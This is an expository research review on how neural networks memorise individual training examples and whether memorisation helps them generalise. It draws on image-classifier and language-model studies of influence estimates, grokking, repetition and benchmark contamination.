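The high-influence pairs in CIFAR-100 link 964 training images to 888 test images. In the conference version of the paper, Feldman and Zhang report that removing the 964 training images lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random ones. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. The comparison with 11,000 random images overstates how much the 964 help in general, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on this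 test set. On a new test set, the 964 images would probably matter less and other memorised images more.

The 964 images are about 5% of the memorised images in CIFAR-100, and the corresponding share in ImageNet is below 1%. Feldman's theory allows for this, since a learner has to store many useless labels along with the useful ones. The size of the test sets also limits what the method can find. ImageNet has about 25 training images for every test image, so most memorised images would have no close match in the test set even if they could help with future images.

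High influence is direct evidence for coupling, Feldman's assumption that a model treats a training example and other members of its group alike. Coupling seems to depend on the images being similar and the labels being meaningful. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same randomly labelled images. All the networks learned the training labels almost perfectly, but they confidently made different predictions on unseen images. They would have agreed if each had copied the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity.

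### Whether larger classifiers memorise more

In *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) applied the same estimator to networks of different sizes, using 400 models for each setting. On CIFAR-100, the average memorisation score rose as networks grew from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. By 20 layers, accuracy on images included in training was already close to 100%, while accuracy on images left out kept improving. On ImageNet, even the largest networks they tried did not fit all their training images, and average memorisation rose with network size throughout.

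As network size increased, the scores of some images rose and others fell. The table shows these changes for CIFAR-100 images, using two thresholds for what counts as a change.

| Memorisation score as networks grow | Ignoring changes below 0.05 | Ignoring changes below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
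| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Images whose memorisation scores fall as model size increases, or rise and then fall, make up 46% of the total with the lower threshold and 29% with the higher one. Both shares are below half, although the paper's abstract states that larger models memorise most examples less.

Lukasik and colleagues inspected images of each kind. Images with constant scores were mostly easy ones that networks of any size could label without memorising. Images with falling scores, or scores that rose and then fell, tended to be hard but correctly labelled. Images with rising scores often had a wrong label or more than one reasonable label, such as an image labelled "sunflower" that also contained a bee.

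This suggests that a larger network can work out the labels of many hard images from the rest of the data, so it has less need to memorise them. More of the labels it still memorises are unlikely to help with anything else. Because an image's memorisation score depends on the network, a high score does not reliably show that the image belongs to the long tail.

Studies of language models have generally found that larger models memorise more. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports stronger and more persistent memorisation in the larger Pythia models. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that larger models reproduced more training sequences and that more of these were rare. These results may be compatible with those for images, because a language model that makes one pass through its data is far from fitting all of it, and so resembles the ImageNet networks more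 than the CIFAR-100 ones. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that, once the data exceeds a model's capacity, memorisation of individual texts declines and more general knowledge takes its place.

Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Distilled students memorised less than ordinary networks of the same size but had higher test accuracy. When a 110-layer teacher trained a 32-layer student, 97% of the images with reduced memorisation were those whose memorisation scores rise with network size. The reduction was therefore mostly in images with ambiguous or wrong labels.

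Less memorisation can therefore go with better generalisation, but the distillation results don't show that memorising the useful examples was unnecessary. The teacher trained on the same images as the student, and its outputs can pass on what it learned from rare ones. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled language models are similarly selective in what they memorise. Of the 706 examples that a distilled student memorised, 676 were easy ones that both the teacher and an ordinarily trained model also memorised.

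### Suppressing memorisation without removing data

A different approach keeps every example in the training set but makes it harder for the network to memorise them. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image a second label, chosen at random. They trained an extra output layer to predict this label from the network's final features, which it could do consistently only if those features identified individual images. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly by the end of training, even though nothing had encouraged the network to produce such features.

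They then added a penalty that pushed the network towards features that the extra layer could not use to predict the random labels. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by about 1.5 points, to 68.5%. They saw no such gain when they reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data, so that no network could memorise them. This control makes it unlikely that the penalty helped merely by disturbing training.

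The same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, and it stopped helping when Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of ImageNet. They suggest that memorisation is useful when a dataset has too few examples of each kind of case for a network to find features that carry over to new cases. A simpler explanation for part of the drop on CIFAR-100 is that many test images have near-duplicates in the training set. The penalty lowered accuracy less on a version of the dataset that replaces those test images with new ones.

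They also tested the penalty on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training images and others very few. With the penalty, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes was sometimes higher and sometimes not.

The penalty may have harmed small classes for a reason other than reduced memorisation, so this result may be weaker support for Feldman's claim than it appears. Suppose a class has 10 training images and the network's features identify only the class. The extra layer can then predict the random label correctly about one time in 10, compared with one in 1,000 for a class of 1,000 images. The penalty therefore discourages the network from recognising small classes, even if it stores nothing about individual images. Becker and colleagues also set the penalty in this test to ten times the value that worked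 best on the full ImageNet.

Suppression was also incomplete. When the penalty acted on the last of the network's 12 layers, memorisation fell there but increased in layers 2 to 6. Suppressing it in every layer did not improve test accuracy. The increase in layers 2 to 6 fits an earlier experiment by Feldman and Zhang, who retrained only the final layer of a network on random subsets of CIFAR-100. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They concluded that most memorisation happens before the final layer. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out of the final layer's training did not remove its effect on the features.

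The two groups of researchers may also have measured different things. Across CIFAR-100 images, the correlation between random-label accuracy and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores was only 0.08. Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score really measures whether a model can generalise to an image from the rest of the data. Two near-identical pictures can both have low scores even if the network has memorised each one. However, with the penalty, networks fitted fewer deliberately wrong labels while accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high, so the penalty affects label memorisation in at least some cases.

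Differentially private training also limits what a model can memorise, by restricting the effect of each example on each update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}(g_i) + z_t\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient from one of the $B$ examples in a batch, $z_t$ is random noise, and clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen maximum. If the maximum is 1, an unusual image with a gradient of length 5 loses four fifths of its effect, while a typical image's gradient of length 0.5 is not shortened. The noise can then hide much of the remaining signal from a rare example.

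Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed this method in a two-layer network in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. In their theory, each image has a clear class feature and a noisy part whose pattern also depends on the class. Tail images are those the network can recognise by the noisy part. Their upper limit on the error rises faster with privacy noise for tail images than for the data as a whole. This makes greater harm to tail images plausible but does not prove it, since the true error can be well below this limit.

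Their experiments with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. The researchers identified atypical test images by how much each image added to the variation within its class. Networks trained without privacy protection had nearly the same accuracy on typical and atypical images, while those trained with it were markedly less accurate on the atypical ones.

The results do not isolate the effect of memorisation, because clipping and noise interfere with all learning, and accuracy on atypical images may fall first when a model gets worse for any reason. A fairer comparison would use a non-private network stopped early enough to have the same overall accuracy as the private one. "Memorising" in this theory also means learning a noisy pattern that other images in the class share, which is closer to learning a weak feature than to remembering one picture.

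Of these designs, Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates come closest to isolating the benefit of a memorised example. Each training image is randomly included or left out across models trained by the same method, and its effect is measured on a particular new image. However, the estimates cannot separate storing a label from learning a feature that happens to occur in only one training image. Experiments that penalise memorisation could address this by checking which test images lose accuracy. If the loss were mainly on the 888 CIFAR-100 test images that have a high-influence training image, it would probably come from reduced memorisation. If all test images were affected about equally, the loss would more likely come from damage to other learning.

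### Tests in language

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Becker and colleagues ran one test on text, in which the language model RoBERTa learned to sort questions and answers by topic. Suppressing memorisation did not improve its accuracy. They take this as a sign that memorisation may have been useful, but the result would be the same if memorisation made no difference.

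Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three text classification tasks. They avoided training thousands of models by using influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly less. To save computation, they trained only the output layer and the last two of the six main layers of a small language model.

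One task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The most memorised sentences were atypical. In the most memorised tenth of negative sentences, an average of 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% across all negative sentences. These sentences typically praise a film's promising start before condemning the rest.

Removing the most memorised 30% of the sentences lowered test accuracy by about 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The difference is about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, averaged over five training runs. Memorised examples also mattered more than random ones in the other two tasks. The design has the same weakness as the image experiments, because removing the sentences with mixed opinions leaves fewer examples of such sentences to learn from.

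Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the subset method to language models. They trained 400 models on each of three collections (web pages, news and Wikipedia articles), and gave each model a random quarter of about two million documents. The models had about 112 million parameters. They measured memorisation and influence as differences in the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly.

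Tables, text in capital letters and passages in several languages had the highest memorisation scores, followed by news reports of particular events. Documents with many near-copies had low scores, because a model trained without one copy had usually trained on another. For most validation documents, which were kept out of training, no single training document had a noticeable influence. Where the influence was strong, the training and validation documents were nearly identical.

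The table lists four pairs of news articles from the paper. The last column shows the training article's influence on the new article divided by the training article's memorisation score, a rough measure of coupling.

| Relation between the two articles | Memorisation | Influence | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.378 | 0.378 | 100% |
| Almost identical report on another website | 0.165 | 0.121 | 73% |
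| Same ice hockey match, slightly different wording | 0.144 | 0.067 | 47% |
| Same food recall, different amounts of detail | 0.209 | 0.036 | 17% |

These are selected examples, but they suggest the benefit shrinks quickly as the wording changes. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 had less influence than those with somewhat lower scores, possibly because many were badly formatted text with no useful content.

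The models were small and made 60 passes through their data, although their predictions on unseen text began to worsen after about five. A large model that trains on each document once might store less of the wording and apply more of the content to new text. Training hundreds of such models would be far too expensive, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a cheaper measure of memorisation. Zhang and colleagues expected that, in more capable models, training on one document might strongly influence predictions on another with the same meaning but no shared text. They suggested testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, which can contain the same information in different words.

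## How stored examples could turn into a general rule

The accumulation claim requires more of stored examples than Feldman's does, because they must lead to a rule that works on cases that don't closely resemble any of them. Huang and colleagues write that models which retain instances for longer can "accumulate signals across batches" and so learn the structure of a task. At least three processes fit that description. The traces of many instances could average into a feature they share. The model could store parts of examples and combine them in new ways. Or it could memorise the examples first and later replace the memorised solution with a general one.

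### Averaging over instances

Suppose each update for a rare task has a part $s$ shared by all instances of the task and a part $e_i$ specific to one instance, and that the specific parts point in unrelated directions. If the model forgets nothing, the sum of the shared parts grows in proportion to the number of instances $n$. The specific parts partly cancel, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. If the specific part of each update is ten times as large as the shared part, the two sums are equal after 100 instances, and the shared sum is larger after that.

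Forgetting limits this. If a fraction $r$ of every trace survives each gap, the ratio of the shared total to the specific total levels off at

$$\frac{|s|}{|e|}\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{1-r}}$$

The expression under the root is the number of instances that the model effectively averages over. It is 1.2 for $r = 0.1$, 19 for $r = 0.9$ and 199 for $r = 0.99$. If the specific parts are ten times as large as the shared one, about 98% of each trace has to survive each gap for the two totals to be equal. This is only an illustration, but it shows why better retention could determine whether a model learns a rule or only a mixture of recent instances.

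If a rule forms this way, remembering particular examples does not help. The details specific to each example are noise, and repeating an old example is worse than adding a new one because it adds the same noise again. Performance on new examples should also improve gradually from the start, without a period when the model can answer only the training examples. The synthetic experiments of Huang and colleagues fit this description, since wide encoders learned the rare tasks even though every batch contained fresh inputs.

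### Combining stored parts

In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study a linear model that benefits from single examples. Each example contains a few features from a very long list. The correct answer is the sum of those features' weights, plus random noise. There are more features than training examples, and training finds the best-fitting set of weights with the smallest overall size.

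Suppose a model answers by adding the weights of the features in each example, and many examples have taught it that a common feature has a weight of 2. One training example contains this feature and a rare feature P, and its answer is 5, so P must have a weight of 3. Another contains the common feature and a rare feature Q, and its answer is 6, so Q must have a weight of 4. Given a new case with all three features, the model adds 2, 3 and 4 and answers 9, although P and Q never appeared together in training.

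Noise in the training answers carries over to the new case. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, each rare weight contains the error of the one example it came from, and the expected squared error on a combination of two rare features is $2\sigma^2$. For a combination of $t$ features that each appeared once, Zhou and colleagues prove that the error from these features is $t\sigma^2$, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

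Preventing the model from memorising increases its error more on the new combination of P and Q than on the training examples. Suppose training also penalises the squared size of the weights, with strength $\lambda$. A feature that appears $m$ times then keeps roughly a fraction $m/(m+\lambda)$ of its weight. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that appears 100 times keeps 99%, but P and Q, which appear once each, keep only half. The model is off by 1.5 on the training example with P and by 2 on the one with Q, and these errors add up to 3.5 on the new combination.

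The proof relies on most training examples containing at most one rare feature. If P and Q had appeared only once, in the same example, the training data would determine the sum of their weights, 7, but not the individual weights. The model would give each a weight of 3.5, so its predictions would be right when P and Q appear together and wrong when either appears alone. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors on rare features were roughly proportional to the noise, but they increased when rare features became frequent enough to appear together often.

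Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on sums of three handwritten digits. In the 32,000 training examples, the digit 0 appeared 77,435 times and the digit 8 only 955 times. The researchers varied the number of 9s. Every test example contained at least one 9, in handwriting that was not in the training data. Networks that processed each picture separately before combining the results did well, but a network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer did much worse.

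To test memorisation more directly, they added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character's picture appeared in only one training example, and each test example contained two of these pictures. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at each training step, and the table compares training without it to training with a strong version.

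| How the network handles the three pictures | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a trained linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a trained two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the one that failed the test. Memorising the parts was therefore not enough, and the network also needed a structure that kept them separate. Comparing the columns is less conclusive, because weight decay limits everything a network learns, including its memory of single pictures. Testing networks trained with the same weight decay on new combinations of common digits would show how much of the damage was specific to the rare pictures.

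In this experiment, memorised examples help with cases unlike any in the training data, which goes beyond Feldman's argument. But they don't create the addition rule. One network has it built in, and the other two can learn it from thousands of sums of common digits. The memorised examples only supply values for the rule to use. The test also reused the exact Omniglot pictures from training, so it shows that the networks could recombine stored parts, but not that they could recognise a new drawing of the same character.

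Language models can also use memorised facts in new ways. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise 100 invented facts about authors, each pairing two names with a meaningless token in place of the words that would normally link them. They then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on 50 of the facts, phrased in ordinary language, and tested it on other phrasings. The runs in the table differ only in the amount of rote learning.

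| Epochs of rote learning | Accuracy with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new phrasings | Probability of the right answer on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

More rote learning helped even after the model could recall every fact. After 10 or 20 epochs of rote learning, fine-tuning on a single fact for eight epochs gave about 75% accuracy on new phrasings. This is good evidence that memorising can cause later generalisation, because the researchers directly varied the amount of rote learning. But no rule could have produced the invented facts, so the model had to store them to answer. It learned that the meaningless token stood for a relation it already knew, which is much easier than discovering a hidden order among 100 symbols.

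### Replacing a memorised solution

In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on half of all the possible equations for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the other half before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach similar accuracy on them.

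The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On another task, with a training set of 25% to 30% of all equations, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on training equations and new ones tended to rise together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most other settings tested, although the million-step example didn't use it.

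Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network with one layer solves addition modulo 113 after grokking. It represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. To choose an answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$, it adds up scores of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

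for five different values of $k$. Each score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. A single value of $k$ would leave close rivals. With $k = 14$, for instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. But with $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so it loses once the network adds the scores together.

Nanda and colleagues knew the method, so they could track it during training. At each stage, they calculated how well the network would do using only these five waves, and how well it would do on the training examples without them. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They divided its progress into three phases.

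| Epochs | Inside the network | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums and does not use the five waves | Good on training sums, poor on new ones |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular method forms and gradually takes over on the training sums | Almost no visible change |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution | Sudden improvement on new sums |

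The general method was therefore largely complete before the sudden improvement, which came as the memorised solution disappeared. On this evidence, the general method existed alongside the memorised answers in the same network and then displaced them, rather than forming gradually from them.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network that already fits its training data would switch. With weight decay, training minimises

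$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that answers correctly can still lower $L_{\text{data}}$ by becoming more confident, but this requires larger parameters, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore favours whichever solution produces confident answers from smaller parameters, even if the other one formed first.

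A memorised solution needs larger parameters as the number of examples grows, while a general rule needs parameters of the same size for any number. Suppose memorising takes one unit of parameter size per example and a rule takes 2,000 units in total. Memorising 1,000 examples then takes half as many units as the rule, and memorising 4,000 takes twice as many. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

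Varma and colleagues' theory led them to look for two effects that nobody had reported. First, if a network that has already learned the rule continues training on far fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again. As they predicted, the network lost its ability to solve new sums, and the strength of the weight decay made no difference to how much it lost. Second, a network trained on close to the critical number of examples might end up mixing the two solutions. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with partial success on new sums, one of them with 83% accuracy. The theory does not explain grokking without weight decay, and the researchers suggest that another effect of training may also favour the general solution.

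The loss of a learned rule matters for the accumulation claim because it shows that keeping a rule can depend on continued exposure. If a task becomes too rare, a network that has learned to solve new instances may go back to memorising a few. The experiment shrank the training set without lengthening the gaps between exposures, so it doesn't show whether long gaps alone would have this effect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still presents these explanations from 2023. Later studies have looked for grokking under conditions closer to ordinary language model training. Huang and colleagues saw it when they injected modular addition into the training data of larger OLMo models. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for it in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters, without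 adding anything to the training data.

In a study of OLMoE, a training text counted as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed there. Scores on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge usually started to rise steadily only after many related texts had been memorised, and the delay was longer for texts that took longer to memorise. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its parts, called experts. The routes that different texts took through the experts became more similar after their loss had stopped changing, which suggests that the model was finding shared ways to process them.

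A low loss is weak evidence of memorisation, though. OLMoE was trained for roughly one pass through its data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict some texts well before it has trained on them. The delay is also between two different abilities, predicting the next word of a mathematical text and solving a mathematics problem. The second may take more training than the first even if memorising the text contributes nothing.

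### Arithmetic learned through repetition

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that repeated examples can be better than new ones for learning three mathematical tasks. If rules came only from averaging over instances, new examples should always be at least as good. In one task, a transformer with 35 million parameters had to multiply two numbers between one and a million and give the remainder after division by 67. All the models trained on 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied.

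| Distinct examples | Average repetitions | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| About 600 million | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models overfitted when examples were repeated too often and learned almost nothing when they were repeated too little. Even with longer training on two billion examples, none of the 19 models that used each example only once learned the task, while 5 of 19 models trained on 100 million distinct examples did.

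Repeating only a small part of the data also worked. In one arrangement, a quarter of the training examples came from a random set of 2.5 million, each repeated about 60 times, and the rest were new. 58% of the 26 models trained this way reached 99% accuracy. On another task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, models trained only on new examples learned to recognise 25 of the divisors from 1 to 100. When a quarter of their training examples came from a fixed set of 50,000, they recognised 67. The benefit was less reliable on the third task, calculating the eigenvalues of 10-by-10 matrices. Of the 105 models trained with a repeated set, 9 passed 60% accuracy, while none of the five trained without one did.

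With 64 examples per batch, a repeated example came up about every 3,100 steps in the divisor task and about every 156,000 steps in the multiplication task. A low learning rate of 0.00001 may have helped the models retain something over such long gaps, but Charton and Kempe did not measure retention.

The repeated examples were chosen at random, so the benefit cannot come from their being especially informative. Choosing them by hand brought little or no improvement. However, each batch had to mix repeated and new examples, and models failed when each batch contained only one kind. In the divisor task, Charton and Kempe also tried replacing the repeated set after every 10 to 100 repetitions instead of keeping it for about 3,000. Performance did not change, so the models did not need to remember one particular set until the end of training.

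This is strong evidence that repetition can cause a model to learn a rule, since the researchers controlled how often examples appeared and kept the total amount of training fixed. It is less certain whether repetition works through memorisation. The researchers write only that "repetition, and possibly memorization" helps, and they did not test whether the models that remembered the repeated examples better were also the ones that learned the rule. Grokking is not an obvious explanation either, because these models did not show its characteristic delay and had millions of training examples instead of a few thousand.

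### The plateau before facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason why repetition might help. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with about 44 million parameters on invented biographies, in which each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on each person with sentence patterns it had not trained on for that person, so remembering a biography word for word was not enough.

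The model first learned how common each answer was overall, such as which birthplaces appeared most often. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model with no information about individuals. It started to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The researchers infer from this that a model may need several biographies of the same person to detect that the attributes belong to that person.

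During the plateau, the model was learning which earlier words to use. A transformer uses attention to control how much each word's processing draws on earlier words. To recall a birthplace, it has to draw on the person's name, and attention to the name increased while performance stayed flat. Zucchet and colleagues tested how much attention mattered by training a new model from scratch with attention patterns copied from an earlier one. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with those of an untrained model, probably because these early patterns focused on the type of attribute and gave little weight to the name.

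Their explanation is that, once the model attends to the name, a wrong prediction corrects how it processes that name. Before that, the correction spreads over irrelevant words. The model therefore learns the general skill of looking up a person before it stores individual facts, the reverse of the order in grokking.

Uneven data shortened the plateau. When the $i$-th most common person appeared with a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, the plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. The model then took longer to learn about the rarest people, so training worked best when it started with a small group of people and added everyone else later. That way, the model saw the same names often while it was learning to look them up, and saw names more evenly afterwards.

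Zucchet and colleagues suggest that repetition may help with arithmetic for a similar reason. The learning curves for multiplication also had long plateaus, and repeating examples may make the relevant relationships easier to detect. If so, early examples could help a model form a general mechanism without being remembered themselves. The researchers note that the final model does not retain data from before the end of the plateau. This supports part of the accumulation claim, because early exposures have a lasting benefit, but that benefit no longer depends on retaining the examples.

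### Cause or competitor

Networks often memorise examples before they learn a general rule. Memorisation may be a necessary stage in learning the rule, or it may produce a competing solution that forms faster. Slowing memorisation without changing the task would help to distinguish these explanations. The rule should appear later if memorisation is necessary, but at the same time or earlier if the two solutions only compete.

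Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, come closest to this test by comparing models of different sizes. They trained small transformers on half of all possible divisions modulo a prime and recorded how many epochs each took to solve the other half. They also measured how long the same models took to memorise an equal number of equations with random answers, which no rule could predict.

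Their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For the prime 113, the answers to the 6,328 training equations amount to about 43,000 bits, so a model needs roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise them. But having enough capacity did not mean that a model memorised quickly. The time it took, in epochs, followed

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f}$$

where $f$ is the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill. By this formula, a model with twice the necessary capacity takes about 3,100 epochs, and one with ten times the necessary capacity takes only 37.

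Small models with enough capacity to memorise the equations learned the rule without delay, because they found it sooner than they could have memorised that many random answers. Larger models memorised first and showed grokking. The model size at which grokking began to appear consistently was correlated with the size at which learning the rule and memorising random answers took equally long, though the two sizes did not match exactly. When Song and Ye extended their formulas to larger primes, they predicted that above about 168 no model size would show a delay in every run. Results for the primes 197 and 199 fitted this prediction.

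This is good evidence that a model can learn modular division without first memorising every training example. It also suggests another explanation for the OLMo result, in which only larger models showed grokking. The delay may have appeared because those models could memorise faster, rather than because memorising helped them find the rule. But Song and Ye acknowledge that a model may memorise some examples while learning the rule, and the accumulation claim requires only partial memories.

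Other evidence also favours competition. Varma and colleagues simulated a rule and a memorised solution, each with an adjustable strength. When the rule was slower to learn but more efficient, the simulation reproduced grokking. When both were learned equally fast, performance on new cases improved immediately. Competition is therefore enough to produce the delay, but the simulation could not test whether a rule needs memorised examples, because neither solution could build on the other. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on algorithmic tasks in real networks, and in *Omnigrok* they attribute the delay to the size of the network's weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test performance disappeared when the network had enough data.

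Models can also rely partly on a general method to reproduce memorised exceptions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found this in models that learned a reasoning task from data with some deliberately wrong answers. To answer correctly, a model first has to identify an intermediate item that links two facts. Removing this item from the model's internal activations made it worse at reproducing the wrong answers it had memorised, although the effect on correct answers was larger.

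None of these experiments tests whether removing the traces of individual examples partway through training makes the rule take longer to form. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, says that "very basic gaps remain" in understanding how memorisation develops. Modular addition would be a good place to start, because Nanda and colleagues can already separate the waves that the rule uses from the rest of the network's output. Researchers could apply the penalty that Becker and colleagues used on image classifiers, which discourages features that identify individual examples. The penalty would not rule out the general solution, because the final features need to encode only the answer, and about 34 training sums share each answer. If the rule formed just as quickly with the penalty, partial memories in the final layer would not be necessary either,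 though researchers would have to check that memorisation had not moved to earlier layers.

Testing the accumulation claim would also require controlling how long the models retain examples. Two models could receive the same number of rare-task examples at the same steps, with one receiving new examples each time and the other receiving repeats from a small set. If the rule comes from averaging, the model with new examples should do better. If it comes from strengthening memories of particular examples, the model with repeats should do better, and its advantage should shrink when the gaps between repeats are too long for those memories to last. Charton and Kempe compared new examples with repeats and found that repetition worked better, but they did not vary the gap separately from the number of repetitions.

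## When memorised examples do not carry over

Memorising an example does not always help a model with other cases. *Hubble* inserted questions from standard benchmarks, with their correct answers, into the pretraining data of its language models. It then tested the models on these questions and on others from the same benchmarks.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

In models trained on 100 billion tokens, adding one copy of each question to the training data was enough to raise accuracy on the added questions from three benchmarks: PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a description) and PIQA (physical common sense). On questions the researchers had left out, these models did no better than models trained without the added questions, apart from small gains on PopQA and under some ways of scoring HellaSwag.

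On WinoGrande, another test of common sense, the models trained with inserted questions did worse than the standard models on the questions left out. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two possible fillers, and has a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. An invented example is "The book didn't fit in the bag because the ___ was too big", where the answer changes from "book" to "bag" if "big" becomes "small". The researchers inserted only one question from each pair, and the models did worse on its twin than on other unseen questions.

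This result suggests that coupling, Feldman's assumption that a model treats similar cases alike, can also do harm. A model that has stored "because the book was too big" and treats its twin the same way will again fill the blank with "book", which is wrong for the twin. Coupling helps only when cases that look alike to the model also share an answer.

The memory was also tied to the format. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande questions as multiple choice and tested them as sentences with a blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scored no better than chance on the originals. The MMLU result is weaker evidence because the models may have been unable to handle this kind of question at all. Even the standard model with eight billion parameters scored only 28% after training on 100 billion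 tokens, and guessing scores 25%. Wu and colleagues also found that rote-learned facts became usable in new phrasings after a little fine-tuning, which the *Hubble* models did not receive.

Many questions in ELLie, a test of sentences with words left out, share their first sentence with other questions in the test. Models with insertions had therefore already trained on part of some questions that the researchers had never inserted. This overlap may explain why these models scored over 50% even on those questions, while standard models scored close to zero.

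### Why the invented tasks carried over

The larger models that Huang and colleagues trained did learn to compare pairs of symbols absent from their training data. One difference from PopQA is that each symbol appears in about 100 training pairs, so a new pair combines two symbols that the model has already compared with many others. In PopQA, knowing one person's occupation is almost no help in predicting another's, so Feldman's theory would not predict a gain there either.

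The pattern of repetition also differed. By the approximate proportions in *Hubble*, about half of the inserted copies came from the 4% of texts repeated most often. A model can lower its loss on those texts by memorising them, even if it learns nothing about the task. In the comparison task, all training pairs came up about equally often.

The comparison task also has a much simpler rule, a single hidden order of the symbols. WinoGrande requires knowledge about objects, people and motives that a model could hardly learn from a few thousand sentences.

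These three differences occur together, so the two sets of results cannot show which matters most. Researchers could separate them by training on the comparison task with the same total number of instances but fewer distinct pairs. If large models then memorised the pairs without learning the order, too little variety would be enough to explain the failure, even when the rule is simple.

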